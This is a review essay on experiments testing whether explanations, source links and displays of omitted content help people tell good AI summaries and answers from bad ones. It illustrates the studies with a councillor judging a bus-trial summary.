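In 1978, Langer and colleagues had a researcher approach 120 people at a library photocopier and ask to go first. The researcher gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

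Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They call the empty reason a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but gives no information. The ridership sentence is nearly a placebic explanation, because a summariser's job is to pick out the important findings, so "it is the most important" adds little to the fact that the finding is in the summary.

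Eiband and colleagues tested whether placebic explanations also work for software by having 30 people use a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. She wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but would eat it if avoiding it affected her results too much. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the system was.

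Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody without an explanation chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. With groups this small, the difference in choices could be due to chance, though the difference in stated trust is less likely to be.

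The placebic explanations did have some content, however. One told users that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. This doesn't explain how the algorithm works, but it does promise the best result. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise and not to the word "because".

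A later experiment with a plainer placebo produced a different result. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert gave 37 students aged 13 to 18 mathematics exercises recommended by the learning platform Wiski. The only reason the placebo gave for a recommendation was that "this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". The real explanation described the exercise as matching the student's level, predicted how many attempts it would take, and showed how many attempts similar students had needed.

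Students who saw real explanations scored higher on a combined measure of trust than those who saw placebo explanations or none, which suggests that an explanation's content can affect trust too. The difference wasn't significant on a single question about whether they trusted the recommendations. The placebo and no-explanation groups didn't differ significantly on any measure, but each group had only 12 or 13 students, so the placebo might still have had a modest effect.

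Ooge and colleagues cite work by Nourani and colleagues in which meaningless explanations made people think an image-recognition system was less accurate. This result may differ from the others because viewers can notice when an explanation conflicts with an image, which isn't possible with a statement like "this is what the algorithm calculated". The experiments also differed in other ways. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding found that citations raised trust even when they were random.

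None of these experiments compared good and bad output, so they show how reasons affect trust in general, but not whether reasons help people tell good output from bad. They do show that a test of a summariser's explanations needs to compare the ridership sentence with more than no explanation, because the mere presence of a reason might raise trust. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a placebic condition, in which the explanation gives no information. For summaries, this could be "I included this because my analysis selected it". Any extra effect of the real reason would then have to come from its content.

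### Good arguments for wrong answers

Experiments with language models have gone further by testing how people respond when the model is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, but participants didn't know how many. Half of the answers came with explanations, which the researchers produced by asking ChatGPT why Theta's answer was right, even when it was wrong, so participants could see a fluent argument for a wrong answer as well as for a right one.

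Kim and colleagues use "explanation" to mean details that support an answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. Philosophers call such details justifying reasons. Yet many of the 16 people in a preliminary study, especially those who knew little about language models, took ChatGPT's explanations as somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. The councillor could make the same mistake with the ridership sentence.

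*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on harder questions. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The graduates could follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

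One group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's reasoning trace, the working that some language models write before they answer, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, written afterwards by another model, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. The table gives the results of both experiments, except for the conditions in which Kim and colleagues added source links.

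| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (right minus wrong, in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | With reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
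| Palod and colleagues | With summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | With argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In the first experiment, people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones when they saw explanations. Discrimination was negative because the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong. It improved by 6.4 points with explanations, but that may mean little, because people already accepted 78% of the wrong answers without them, which left less room for an increase. Kim and colleagues report that the effect of source links on agreement depended significantly on whether the answer was right, but they report no such dependence for explanations. The result resembles that of explanation A in the example of the forty summaries.

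The explanations didn't seem to help people notice weak answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. With an explanation, they were more confident in their final answers in both cases and asked fewer follow-up questions. They wanted to ask a follow-up question for 65.3% of the wrong answers when they had no explanation or sources, and for 27.6% when they had an explanation. This would be a problem for the councillor, since "What did you leave out?" is one of the most useful questions she could ask a summariser.

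Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They say that only people shown these arguments both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the group with no explanation. But in their figures, people who saw summaries of the reasoning also did both, though less clearly, and people who saw the full traces were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who saw the two-sided arguments.

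The groups are also too small to rank the explanations. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the standard error is roughly 7 points for each discrimination score and about 10 for the difference between two scores. Even the rise from 6.2 to 21.0 is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance, and the 5-point gap between one-sided and two-sided arguments certainly could be. Two-sided arguments are worth testing again on more people because they produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers.

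The difference between the two experiments may still be real. A student who knows some physics can follow a derivation and perhaps spot a step that doesn't work, but someone who reads that Brazil has 213 million people usually can't tell whether this is true without looking it up. Explanations may therefore have done more to help people tell good output from bad when they could check some of the reasoning themselves.

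### Feeling helped

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment rated 83.0% of the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote those arguments after the AI had answered. They rated only 56.5% of the actual reasoning traces as helpful.

How helpful people found a trace also misled them about whether the answer was correct. When they found it helpful, they judged 86.7% of the answers to be correct, and 55.8% of their judgements were right. When they found it unhelpful, they judged only 35.6% of the answers to be correct, and 66.7% of their judgements were right. People seem to have relied too much on a clear explanation as a sign of a correct answer. Tuning a summariser to produce explanations that users rate highly could therefore make its explanations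 of bad selections more convincing.

People may find it just as hard to tell whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw responses in isolation found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

Written reasons can satisfy people without reliably improving their judgement, even when human experts write them. In *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), 406 people, including journalists, used an AI's rating to help judge whether news items were true. One group saw only the rating, another also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and a third saw written reasons. Human fact-checkers wrote these reasons to imitate what an ideal system would produce.

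Both kinds of explanation raised people's ratings of the tool's usefulness and clarity. Crowd workers and journalists both had the highest median accuracy with the written reasons, but individual results also varied much more. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that explanations don't consistently improve performance and can make people overconfident. The higher median also doesn't show that people got better at telling good output from bad, because if the AI was usually right, they could have scored better just by agreeing with it more.

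Experiments can measure people's overconfidence in a model separately from their ability to tell its good output from bad. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) measured both in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, varying the length of a model's explanations and how well the wording matched the model's confidence. According to Palod and colleagues, people overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations.

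A model can defend a wrong answer at as much length as a right one, and Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people favour longer and more detailed explanations. Wording such as "I'm fairly sure" or "this is a guess" can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, provided that the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. However, Palod and colleagues cite research by Xiong and colleagues that found models often overstate their confidence. A summariser might express doubt about its selection by saying, "It was a close call between ridership and the complaints of disabled passengers." This would tell the councillor that there had been complaints, whatever effect it had on her confidence.

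### When people could have checked

If reasons help only when people can check them, is it enough to give people something to check them against? In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question using job applications. The system wasn't a language model, and its explanations were bar charts, but the experiment shows what people do when a reason conflicts with evidence in front of them.

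In a 2022 study, 218 people each read six CVs and rated how well the applicants suited a job, from 0 to 100%. They also saw an algorithm's score, which was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants saw a chart showing how features such as grades and English skills affected each score.

The charts accompanying the inaccurate scores were also wrong, and anyone who compared them with the CVs could have noticed. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English as counting strongly against her, although her CV listed an above-average grade and fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues expected such conflicts to alert people to the errors.

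The charts had the opposite effect. They made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than people who didn't. They also felt they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58 out of 5). Increasing people's reliance mainly on bad output is worse than a general rise in trust.

People noticed some of the errors. Inaccurate scores surprised them more, and they trusted the algorithm less when its score surprised them. But the charts didn't make them more likely to notice errors, even though they could check the score on the same page. Perhaps a wrong score with a tidy breakdown looks like a considered judgement, and people look for ways to reconcile it with the CV.

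Contradictions inside an explanation can be easier to notice. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

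This is the best evidence in these experiments that the content of a language model's reasons can help people reject its errors. But the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and those answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. No explanation of a right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't test whether contradictions would also put people off right answers. Seven in ten people still accepted the wrong answer when the explanation contradicted it.

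The same figures give a rough idea of how often flaws would have to show before explanations did more good than harm. Without an explanation, people accepted about 73% of wrong answers (averaged over answers with and without sources). Suppose a share *x* of the explanations of wrong answers contain a contradiction. People would then accept this share of the wrong answers:

acceptance = 83.3% − *x* × (83.3% − 69.7%)

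This falls to 73% only when *x* reaches about three quarters. In the experiment *x* was one quarter, so the explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers overall. The calculation assumes that people would respond to other contradictions as they did to these three, though they might become warier if contradictions were common. But it shows why occasional contradictions don't offset the general persuasiveness of explanations.

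### Checking a reason for a selection

Every experiment that measured how well people could tell good output from bad had a standard of correctness. The standard was a worked answer for the exam problems and the judgement of six psychology graduate students for the job applicants. The researchers kept the applicants on whom the students agreed most. Using human judgement as the standard is closer to content selection, where experts often disagree, so the unhelpful effect of the bar charts can't be dismissed as peculiar to factual questions.

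The general rise in acceptance probably carries over to summaries, because it seems to depend on people finding an explanation fluent and satisfying, and a model can write such an explanation for almost any selection. For example, it could defend putting ridership ahead of the complaints, or the reverse, without saying anything false. The improvement in telling good output from bad is less likely to carry over, because it seems to depend on people being able to see contradictions or steps in an argument, and a reason like "It is the report's most important finding" contains neither.

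Explaining a selection might help users more than explaining a factual answer. An explanation of a factual answer needn't mention the alternatives, but "I included this because..." reminds the reader that the summariser left other things out. Some users might then wonder what these were and trust the summary less. The missing experiment is needed to show whether this effect is large enough to matter.

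The councillor can check some reasons against the summary, much as Kim and colleagues' participants could check the claim about Brazil. Suppose the stated reason is that the summariser prioritised the findings affecting the most passengers, but one of the four findings in the summary is about new uniforms for twelve drivers. She can see without opening the report that the summariser either didn't use this criterion or applied it badly. This check works only if the criterion is specific enough that a summary could violate it.

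Such a check would catch a finding that shouldn't be there more easily than one that is missing. If all four findings affected many passengers, the summary would look consistent with the criterion even if it had left out a fifth that affected more. To notice an omission, she needs her own expectation of what the summary should include. A councillor who has heard from disabled constituents may be surprised that the summary doesn't mention access, as some participants were surprised by the low scores for good applicants. Writing down what she expects to find before she reads the summary might make an omission easier to notice, though none of these experiments tested this.

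She can also check the stated reason against what she needs. This suggests a way to run the missing experiment without assuming that every document has one correct summary. Researchers could ask some participants to read as accountants judging the cost of the scheme, and others to read on behalf of disabled passengers. The same summary would then suit one group but not the other. If it suited the accountants, a useful reason would make them more willing to accept it and the other group less willing, whereas a merely persuasive reason would make both groups more willing.

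Two-sided arguments, which Sarkar also recommends, would be a good candidate for such a test because they were promising for people with some relevant knowledge. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought they might solve a problem given more time were right in 64.0% of their judgements with two-sided arguments and 47.4% with no explanation. Both figures are based on a small number of judgements. The councillor is in a similar position to these participants, since she knows a good deal about buses and hasn't had time to read the report.

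To argue against including a finding in a summary, the summariser would have to name what could have taken its place. For example, it could write, "Ridership shows whether people use the scheme, but the space could have gone to the complaints of disabled passengers, who have fewer alternatives." This gives the reader something to weigh that the original sentence didn't, mostly because it tells her about the complaints. If the summariser had overlooked them, it might have named a minor finding instead, and she would have read a balanced case for and against including ridership without learning what was missing.

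## Do links to the source help people judge a summary?

The councillor can click the source link on the ridership sentence and check the statement in a few seconds, instead of asking why ridership is in the summary. She can't do the same with an explanation such as "it is the report's most important finding". Anything else she can learn from the link depends on how it was produced, and most systems add links in a separate step after writing the summary.

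### How programs make the links

*Towards Explainable AI* (Norkute, Herger and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that highlights the source using the summariser's own attention scores. Thomson Reuters had trained a neural network to summarise the allegations in court cases. For each word it wrote, the network computed attention scores that set how much weight to give each word of the source. The researchers averaged these scores over the whole summary, smoothed them across five neighbouring words, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and shaded the court document in blue to match. The shading therefore applies to the whole summary and doesn't show which source words had the most weight for a particular sentence.

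For the comparison highlights, a program found the source sentences that shared the most two-word sequences with the finished summary and coloured them all in one shade. It uses only the two texts, so it would work just as well on a summary written by a person.

A language model can instead match a summary to its source by meaning. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) had GPT-4 summarise medical notes, split each summary into small claims, and find the passage in the note matching each claim. Clinicians checked 159 of these links and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong, mostly because the summary contained invented information. The researchers acknowledge that such links don't necessarily reflect how the model produced the summary.

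Other systems search for sources after the AI has written its text. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then linked every summary sentence to the sentence in the note with the most similar list. Irons and colleagues used a keyword search to fetch the three paragraphs closest to an AI's answer. Ding ran finished answers through a web search and cited the top results, so the model may never have used the cited pages, even when they were relevant.

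A passage can resemble a sentence without containing enough to support it. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a stricter test for question answering. They ask the model the same question again with only the linked passage, and the link passes if the answer stays the same. When they asked GPT-4o which sentences its answers rested on, those sentences reproduced the answer 74% of the time on average, compared with 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Retrieving the most similar tenth of the text reproduced the answer in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the collection. These models are old, but the test would be just as useful for new ones.

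This test would be less useful for judging a selection. If a summariser receives only the ridership paragraph, it will report the rise in ridership, because the nine findings that competed for the space are gone. The councillor can use the test to establish that the paragraph is enough to support the sentence, but not to find out why the summariser chose it over the one about disabled passengers. Matching words or meanings wouldn't explain that choice either. Attention scores come closer because they cover the whole source, including the parts left out of the summary. But a high score for ridership and a low one for the complaints would only restate the choice in numbers.

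### Two editors and two kinds of highlight

Norkute and colleagues tested their highlights on the intended users, the trained lawyers at Thomson Reuters who check and correct the machine's summaries by going through court documents of 10 to 100 pages. Only two of these editors took part. Both had more than ten years' experience with the editing tool and about six months' experience with its AI summaries.

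In the first round, each editor corrected 11 summaries with attention highlights and 11 without highlights. Three weeks later they did the same with overlap highlights and new cases. The table gives median times per summary.

| Highlights and editor | With highlights | Without highlights, same round |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, both editors | 82.9 s | 148.0 s |
| Attention, editor 1 | 73.3 s | 131.7 s |
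| Attention, editor 2 | 83.5 s | 170.7 s |
| Overlap, both editors | 117.9 s | 119.5 s |
| Overlap, editor 1 | 117.0 s | 72.2 s |
| Overlap, editor 2 | 129.5 s | 128.0 s |

Attention highlights saved a median of 37% of the time per case, a statistically significant difference, while overlap highlights saved almost none. But attention highlights were tested in the first round and overlap highlights in the second, each against its own baseline, and the baselines differed greatly. Without highlights, editor 1 took 131.7 seconds per case in the first round and 72.2 in the second, which is as fast as the same editor had been with attention highlights. The first round is reasonably good evidence that attention highlights saved these two editors time, but the evidence that they saved more time than overlap highlights is much weaker.

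The interviews suggest why overlap highlights didn't help. The highlights usually marked one short passage, and the editors felt obliged to check that it was the right one as well as checking the summary. When it was wrong, they lost confidence in the system. Attention shading covered the whole document in many tones, much as the editors would scan a case themselves, so one misplaced patch mattered less. The paler areas often held details missing from the summary, and the editors sometimes added them. One summary described an insurance dispute as a car accident, but the shaded passages were mostly the right ones and helped the editor correct it.

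Both editors agreed with the statement "I trusted the summaries generated by the system" after using attention highlights, but were neutral after using overlap highlights. Norkute and colleagues think attention highlights did better partly because they represent the model's decision-making more closely. That may be so, but the two displays also differed in how much text they marked and whether the shading was graded. The editors might have liked an overlap display with graded shading across the document just as much.

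One editor trusted the shading for a worrying reason. Seeing pale blue everywhere and no injuries mentioned, the editor felt sure that "if injuries were there they'd been caught by light blue". The shading can't support this judgement about an omission. The network processed only about the first 4,800 words of each case, and the researchers set the scores for all later text to zero, so injuries on a later page would have had no shading. Even on an early page, if the network gave the injuries little weight, it could have left them out of the summary and shaded them only faintly in the document.

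The attention highlights could help an editor find missing details, but they could also falsely reassure the editor that nothing was missing. Norkute and colleagues timed the editing but didn't score the edited summaries, so they didn't measure which happened more often. Editing time alone can't show this, because an editor who skips unshaded pages also works faster.

### Catching false statements

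The evidence that links help is clearer when the summary contains a false statement and people have a reason to look for it. *Traceable Text* reports the best evidence from summaries. Its 20 participants, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council, answered questions about medical notes with the help of AI summaries. In one part of the study, every summary contained a real GPT-4 error relevant to the question. Half the time, participants could hover over a claim in the summary to see the matching passage highlighted in the note.

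They answered 70% of these questions correctly with the links and 12.5% without. They also took 1.8 minutes per question with the links, instead of 2.9. With summaries that experts had already verified, they scored 90% with the links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Each percentage is based on only about 40 answers, but the gap of nearly 60 points is hard to dismiss as chance.

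People who were nearly always wrong without links felt about as sure of their answers as people who were mostly right with them. So the links probably reduced overconfidence by making people right more often, not by making them more doubtful. The questions required participants to notice where the summary and the note disagreed, so they did not choose to do this checking themselves. The notes were also only about 300 words long.

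Irons and colleagues had 162 participants check facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. Overall accuracy was 85.7% for the group that could open the full article, 83.1% for the group that saw three retrieved paragraphs, and 80.8% for the group that saw a language model's explanation. The differences weren't significant.

These averages hide a large difference, since only 30% of the answers were wrong. The published figures for accuracy and acceptance are enough to work out roughly how people treated the wrong answers:

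wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.30) ÷ 0.60

For the full article, this is (0.715 − 0.857 + 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 26%. The other estimates use the same calculation, and each is rounded separately.

| Support | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points | 45.8 s |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 points | 33.0 s |
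| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 39 points | 25.4 s |

People who saw three paragraphs told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people with the whole article, and took less time. People who saw explanations were the fastest, but they accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also had more trust in the AI that produced the answers (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the full article and 4.3 with the paragraphs). Confidence in individual judgements was nearly the same in all three groups. The instructions described the explanation as another AI's check of whether the answer was correct, but that AI was prompted to justify the answer, although some of its explanations still contained objections.

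The paragraphs did less well when an answer drew on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats or a main finding, and summaries consist largely of such statements. Accuracy on these answers was highest with the full article, though its lead over the paragraphs could be due to chance. None of the wrong answers was a poor choice of content. For example, the false "main finding" of one article was a set of invented figures rather than a true but minor finding.

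Parambath and colleagues' click-to-inspect study is the most recently published of the summarisation studies, though they ran it between November 2023 and January 2024. They asked 46 clinicians, including medical students, to review AI summaries of two invented patient charts. Clicking on any sentence opened the original note at the matching line. The clinicians gave the interface an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and one said the interface made it "much easier to trust the summary".

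The study didn't measure how well clinicians detected unsupported statements, as Parambath and colleagues acknowledge, so it leaves open whether the summary deserved that trust. They also disclose that they hold shares in the company that developed the interface. A design choice that users liked could even hide some errors. The interface showed only the single closest sentence, even when the summary had combined several, and a sentence can be close in meaning to a claim without supporting it. For example, a program that measures similarity may well rate "Ridership rose on Sundays" and "ridership fell on Sundays" as similar. Usability still matters because people are more likely to use a check that takes one click, but they can enjoy using a link without getting better at distrusting bad summaries.

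### Links that nobody opens

In ordinary use, people often don't check the sources. In Ding's study, 303 participants each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw citations that belonged to other people's questions. These random citations still raised trust, though by less than relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

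Of the 1,976 answers with citations, participants checked 193, or just under 10%. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation number to see a web address, not reading the page. Participants trusted the answers they checked less than the others, and Ding takes checking as a sign that they already had doubts, rather than as the cause of those doubts. Nobody scored the answers for accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether participants doubted the inaccurate ones. When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Checking may have removed the extra trust that the citation gave, without making people warier than they would have been with no citation.

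People might check sources more often when the system expresses doubt. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz answers with citations that either supported the answer or were unrelated to it. Some answers began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70% of those answers and for 30% of the others. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with supporting citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones.

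This is only a pilot, with six participants. Combined with the overall adoption rates, its figures imply that people adopted about 99% of the answers whose mismatched citations they hadn't opened, but only about 62% of those whose matching citations they hadn't opened. This is odd, because people who hadn't opened a source shouldn't have been able to tell whether it matched. Sohn and colleagues also don't report adoption separately for right and wrong answers. An admission of doubt could plausibly lead people to check the source, but this needs a proper test.

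Even people who notice the sources may not think they matter. In Łajewska and Balog's comparison of paired answers, notes on sources affected trust most when the question was factual or technical. Workers largely ignored them on questions of opinion, and one wrote that "Sources are not needed for subjective questions".

Links for individual statements moved 27 choices in 100 from the weaker answer to the better one, a list of sources for the whole answer moved 23, and notes about missing coverage moved 19. This ranking is weak evidence of which kind of note helps most, because each kind appeared with different questions and six of the 21 workers supplied 60% of the judgements. An answer without sources also came with a note that it had none, whereas a product that attaches plausible links to everything gives no such warning.

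Whether ridership belongs in the summary is more a matter of opinion than fact, so a councillor who thinks like these workers may not use the links to judge it.

### When a link improves trust

A link can help a person doubt a bad summary only if she opens it and the fault is visible from the passage it leads to. Suppose, as in the example of the forty summaries, that people accept 70% of good summaries and 50% of bad ones when they see no explanation. Suppose also that the mere sight of links raises both figures by 10 points. Let *o* be the share of bad summaries for which people open the link that matters, and *e* the share of those cases in which the passage exposes the fault. People then reject the summary, and they never reject a good one because of its links. This gives:

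bad summaries accepted = 60% × (1 − *o* × *e*)

discrimination = 80% − bad summaries accepted = 20 + 60 × *o* × *e* points

If people open one link in ten, as in Ding's experiment, and every opened link exposes the fault, they accept 54% of the bad summaries. Discrimination rises from 20 to 26 points, but people still accept more bad summaries than the 50% they accept without links. Links bring acceptance of bad summaries below 50% only if *o* × *e* is greater than one sixth. If people open the right link 70% of the time and it exposes the fault in 80% of those cases, they accept about 26% of the bad summaries.

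All these numbers except the one in ten are invented, and the rate would surely be higher for a councillor about to vote than for someone idly questioning a chatbot. But the example shows why experiments on links can seem to disagree. The questions in *Traceable Text* sent people to the source, and Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants hadn't opened enough of the supporting information, so *o* was high in both. The faults were false statements that the source contradicted or failed to support, so *e* was high too. Kim and colleagues' source links also accompanied factual claims, and their effect on agreement depended on whether the answer was right. When the findings in a summary are true but badly chosen, *e* may be close to zero however often people click.

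### What the links reveal in the bus summary

Even if the councillor opens every link in the four-finding summary, whether she discovers a problem with it depends on the kind of problem.

| Fault in the summary | What she finds behind the links | Does she discover the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| It states that drivers support the scheme, but the report doesn't cover their views | No passage, or one about drivers' shifts | Yes, if she reads the passage with some care |
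| It gives the 20% rise in ridership but not the free fares that helped cause it | The rise, with the free fares in the next sentence | Only if she reads past the highlight |
| It spends one of its four places on new uniforms for twelve drivers | An accurate passage about uniforms | Not from the link, though she may think the finding trivial |
| It leaves out the complaints of disabled passengers | Four accurate passages about other things | No |

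In the last case, every check succeeds, and she will probably trust the summary more. Some of that extra trust is reasonable, because the four statements are true, and a summariser that gets its facts right may also be somewhat better at choosing them. But if she takes the four correct links as a sign that the summary is complete, they have made her overconfident.

She might come across the complaints by accident. In *Attribution Gradients*, Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied an interface that makes this more likely. It splits each sentence of an AI's answer into claims and collects passages from the cited papers that support or contradict each one. Clicking a passage opens the paper at that point. They asked 20 people, mostly graduate students, to correct and expand a paragraph of an AI's answer to a scientific question. Each person did this once with the interface and once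 with two existing AI tools for reading papers.

Participants opened about 4.5 papers with the interface and 1.3 with the other tools, and a typical visit to a paper lasted 103 seconds instead of 57. An outside expert, who didn't know which tools had been used, gave the revisions made with the interface an average grade of 3.65 out of 5, compared with 2.35 for the others. Most changes were additions. Participants added an average of 4.4 facts with the interface and 3.25 with the other tools, while corrections were rare and didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Five participants added an incorrect fact, all while using the other tools.

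This is the most encouraging result for selection, because participants found material that the answer lacked. Five added a limitation of a method after seeing a passage that contradicted the answer's claim about that method. They did so even though many of the links were poor. The researchers judged only 52.5% of the passages relevant in a sample of 40 claim-passage pairs, and seven participants noticed passages under the wrong label. But the task was to improve a paragraph, with time set aside to read the sources, so the result doesn't show that someone who wanted a quick summary would read the sources too.

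Searching for contradicting passages may reveal some omissions. If the bus summary contained the claim "passengers were happy with the scheme", such a search should bring up the complaints. But the actual summary reports only that ridership rose, which the complaints don't contradict. The more careful and specific a summary's statements are, the less a search for contradictions will find. Participants also didn't always look for contradictions. Of the nine who filtered the passages by type, all chose direct support and only two chose direct contradiction.

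Links could also work in the other direction, from the source to the summary. *Traceable Text* let readers hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that had a counterpart in the summary, so the unhighlighted passages were the ones the summary had left out. Some participants found passages they wanted to understand that the summary didn't address. Checking the unhighlighted text is manageable in a 300-word note. In a long report on a bus trial, that text would include timetables, appendices and the six omitted findings, and the councillor would need some way to tell which parts to read.

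## What happens when people are shown omissions, limits and doubtful passages?

A list of the findings missing from the bus summary would show the councillor which parts of the report to read. She could also use it to judge the selection without the summariser's reasons. She would see that disabled passengers had complained, and she knows better than any program whether that matters to her vote. Other designs also leave the judgement to the user, by comparing two summaries, stating a system's known limits, or marking the passages it may have got wrong.

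### Keeping omitted content in view

Text dimming, an early design from 2024, keeps the whole document on the screen but shows the less important words in paler print. A reader can skim the dark words and go back to the pale ones if something seems to be missing. This makes it easier to recover from a bad selection, but the councillor would still have to scroll through the entire report. She might also take pale print as a sign that she can safely skip a passage, just as one of the Thomson Reuters editors read too much into pale blue shading.

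The legal prototype by Farzi and colleagues lists omitted facts instead of displaying the whole document. It can also compare two summaries of the same testimony, which a lawyer may have after trying two prompts or two models. The prototype checks both summaries against its list of key facts. It highlights facts found in both in green, those only in the first in blue, and those only in the second in yellow, then lists the facts found in neither. The demonstration uses nine public transcripts, averaging about 3,760 lines, and compares a summary written to be concise with one written to be comprehensive.

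Two bus summaries side by side would help the councillor most where they differ. If only one mentioned the complaints, the highlighting would show her an omission she couldn't have noticed by reading the other alone. But two summarisers may share a weakness, such as neglecting the middle of a long report, and only the list of facts missing from both would reveal it. That list could be very long, and somebody would have to decide which omissions to show first, which is the original selection problem again. Farzi and colleagues would like lawyers to be able to label facts as vital, which would at least give this decision to the person who knows what the summary is for.

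They describe a demonstration and report no user study, so it isn't known whether lawyers choose or edit summaries better with the prototype.

### Less trust, the same edits

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, did test a display of omissions on users. Their system answers questions about a set of scientific papers and shows how the answer compares with what the papers say. It works in three steps:

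1. Before anyone asks a question, a language model goes through the papers paragraph by paragraph and extracts their claims. A search program attaches supporting passages to each claim.
2. When a user asks a question, one model answers it and another splits the answer into claims.
3. The system picks out the papers' claims that are relevant to the question and matches them with the claims in the answer.

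Teal cards show matched claims, and red cards show relevant claims missing from the answer. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers. The system also flags statements in the answer that may lack support.

The participants were 26 scientists and research engineers at NASA. They edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary source links for the other. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived, counting only words that carry content:

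reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | 0.137 |

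Trust fell by 0.54 points, a medium-sized effect (*d* = 0.44 standard deviations). Reliance and confidence didn't change significantly, and people found PaperTrail harder to use.

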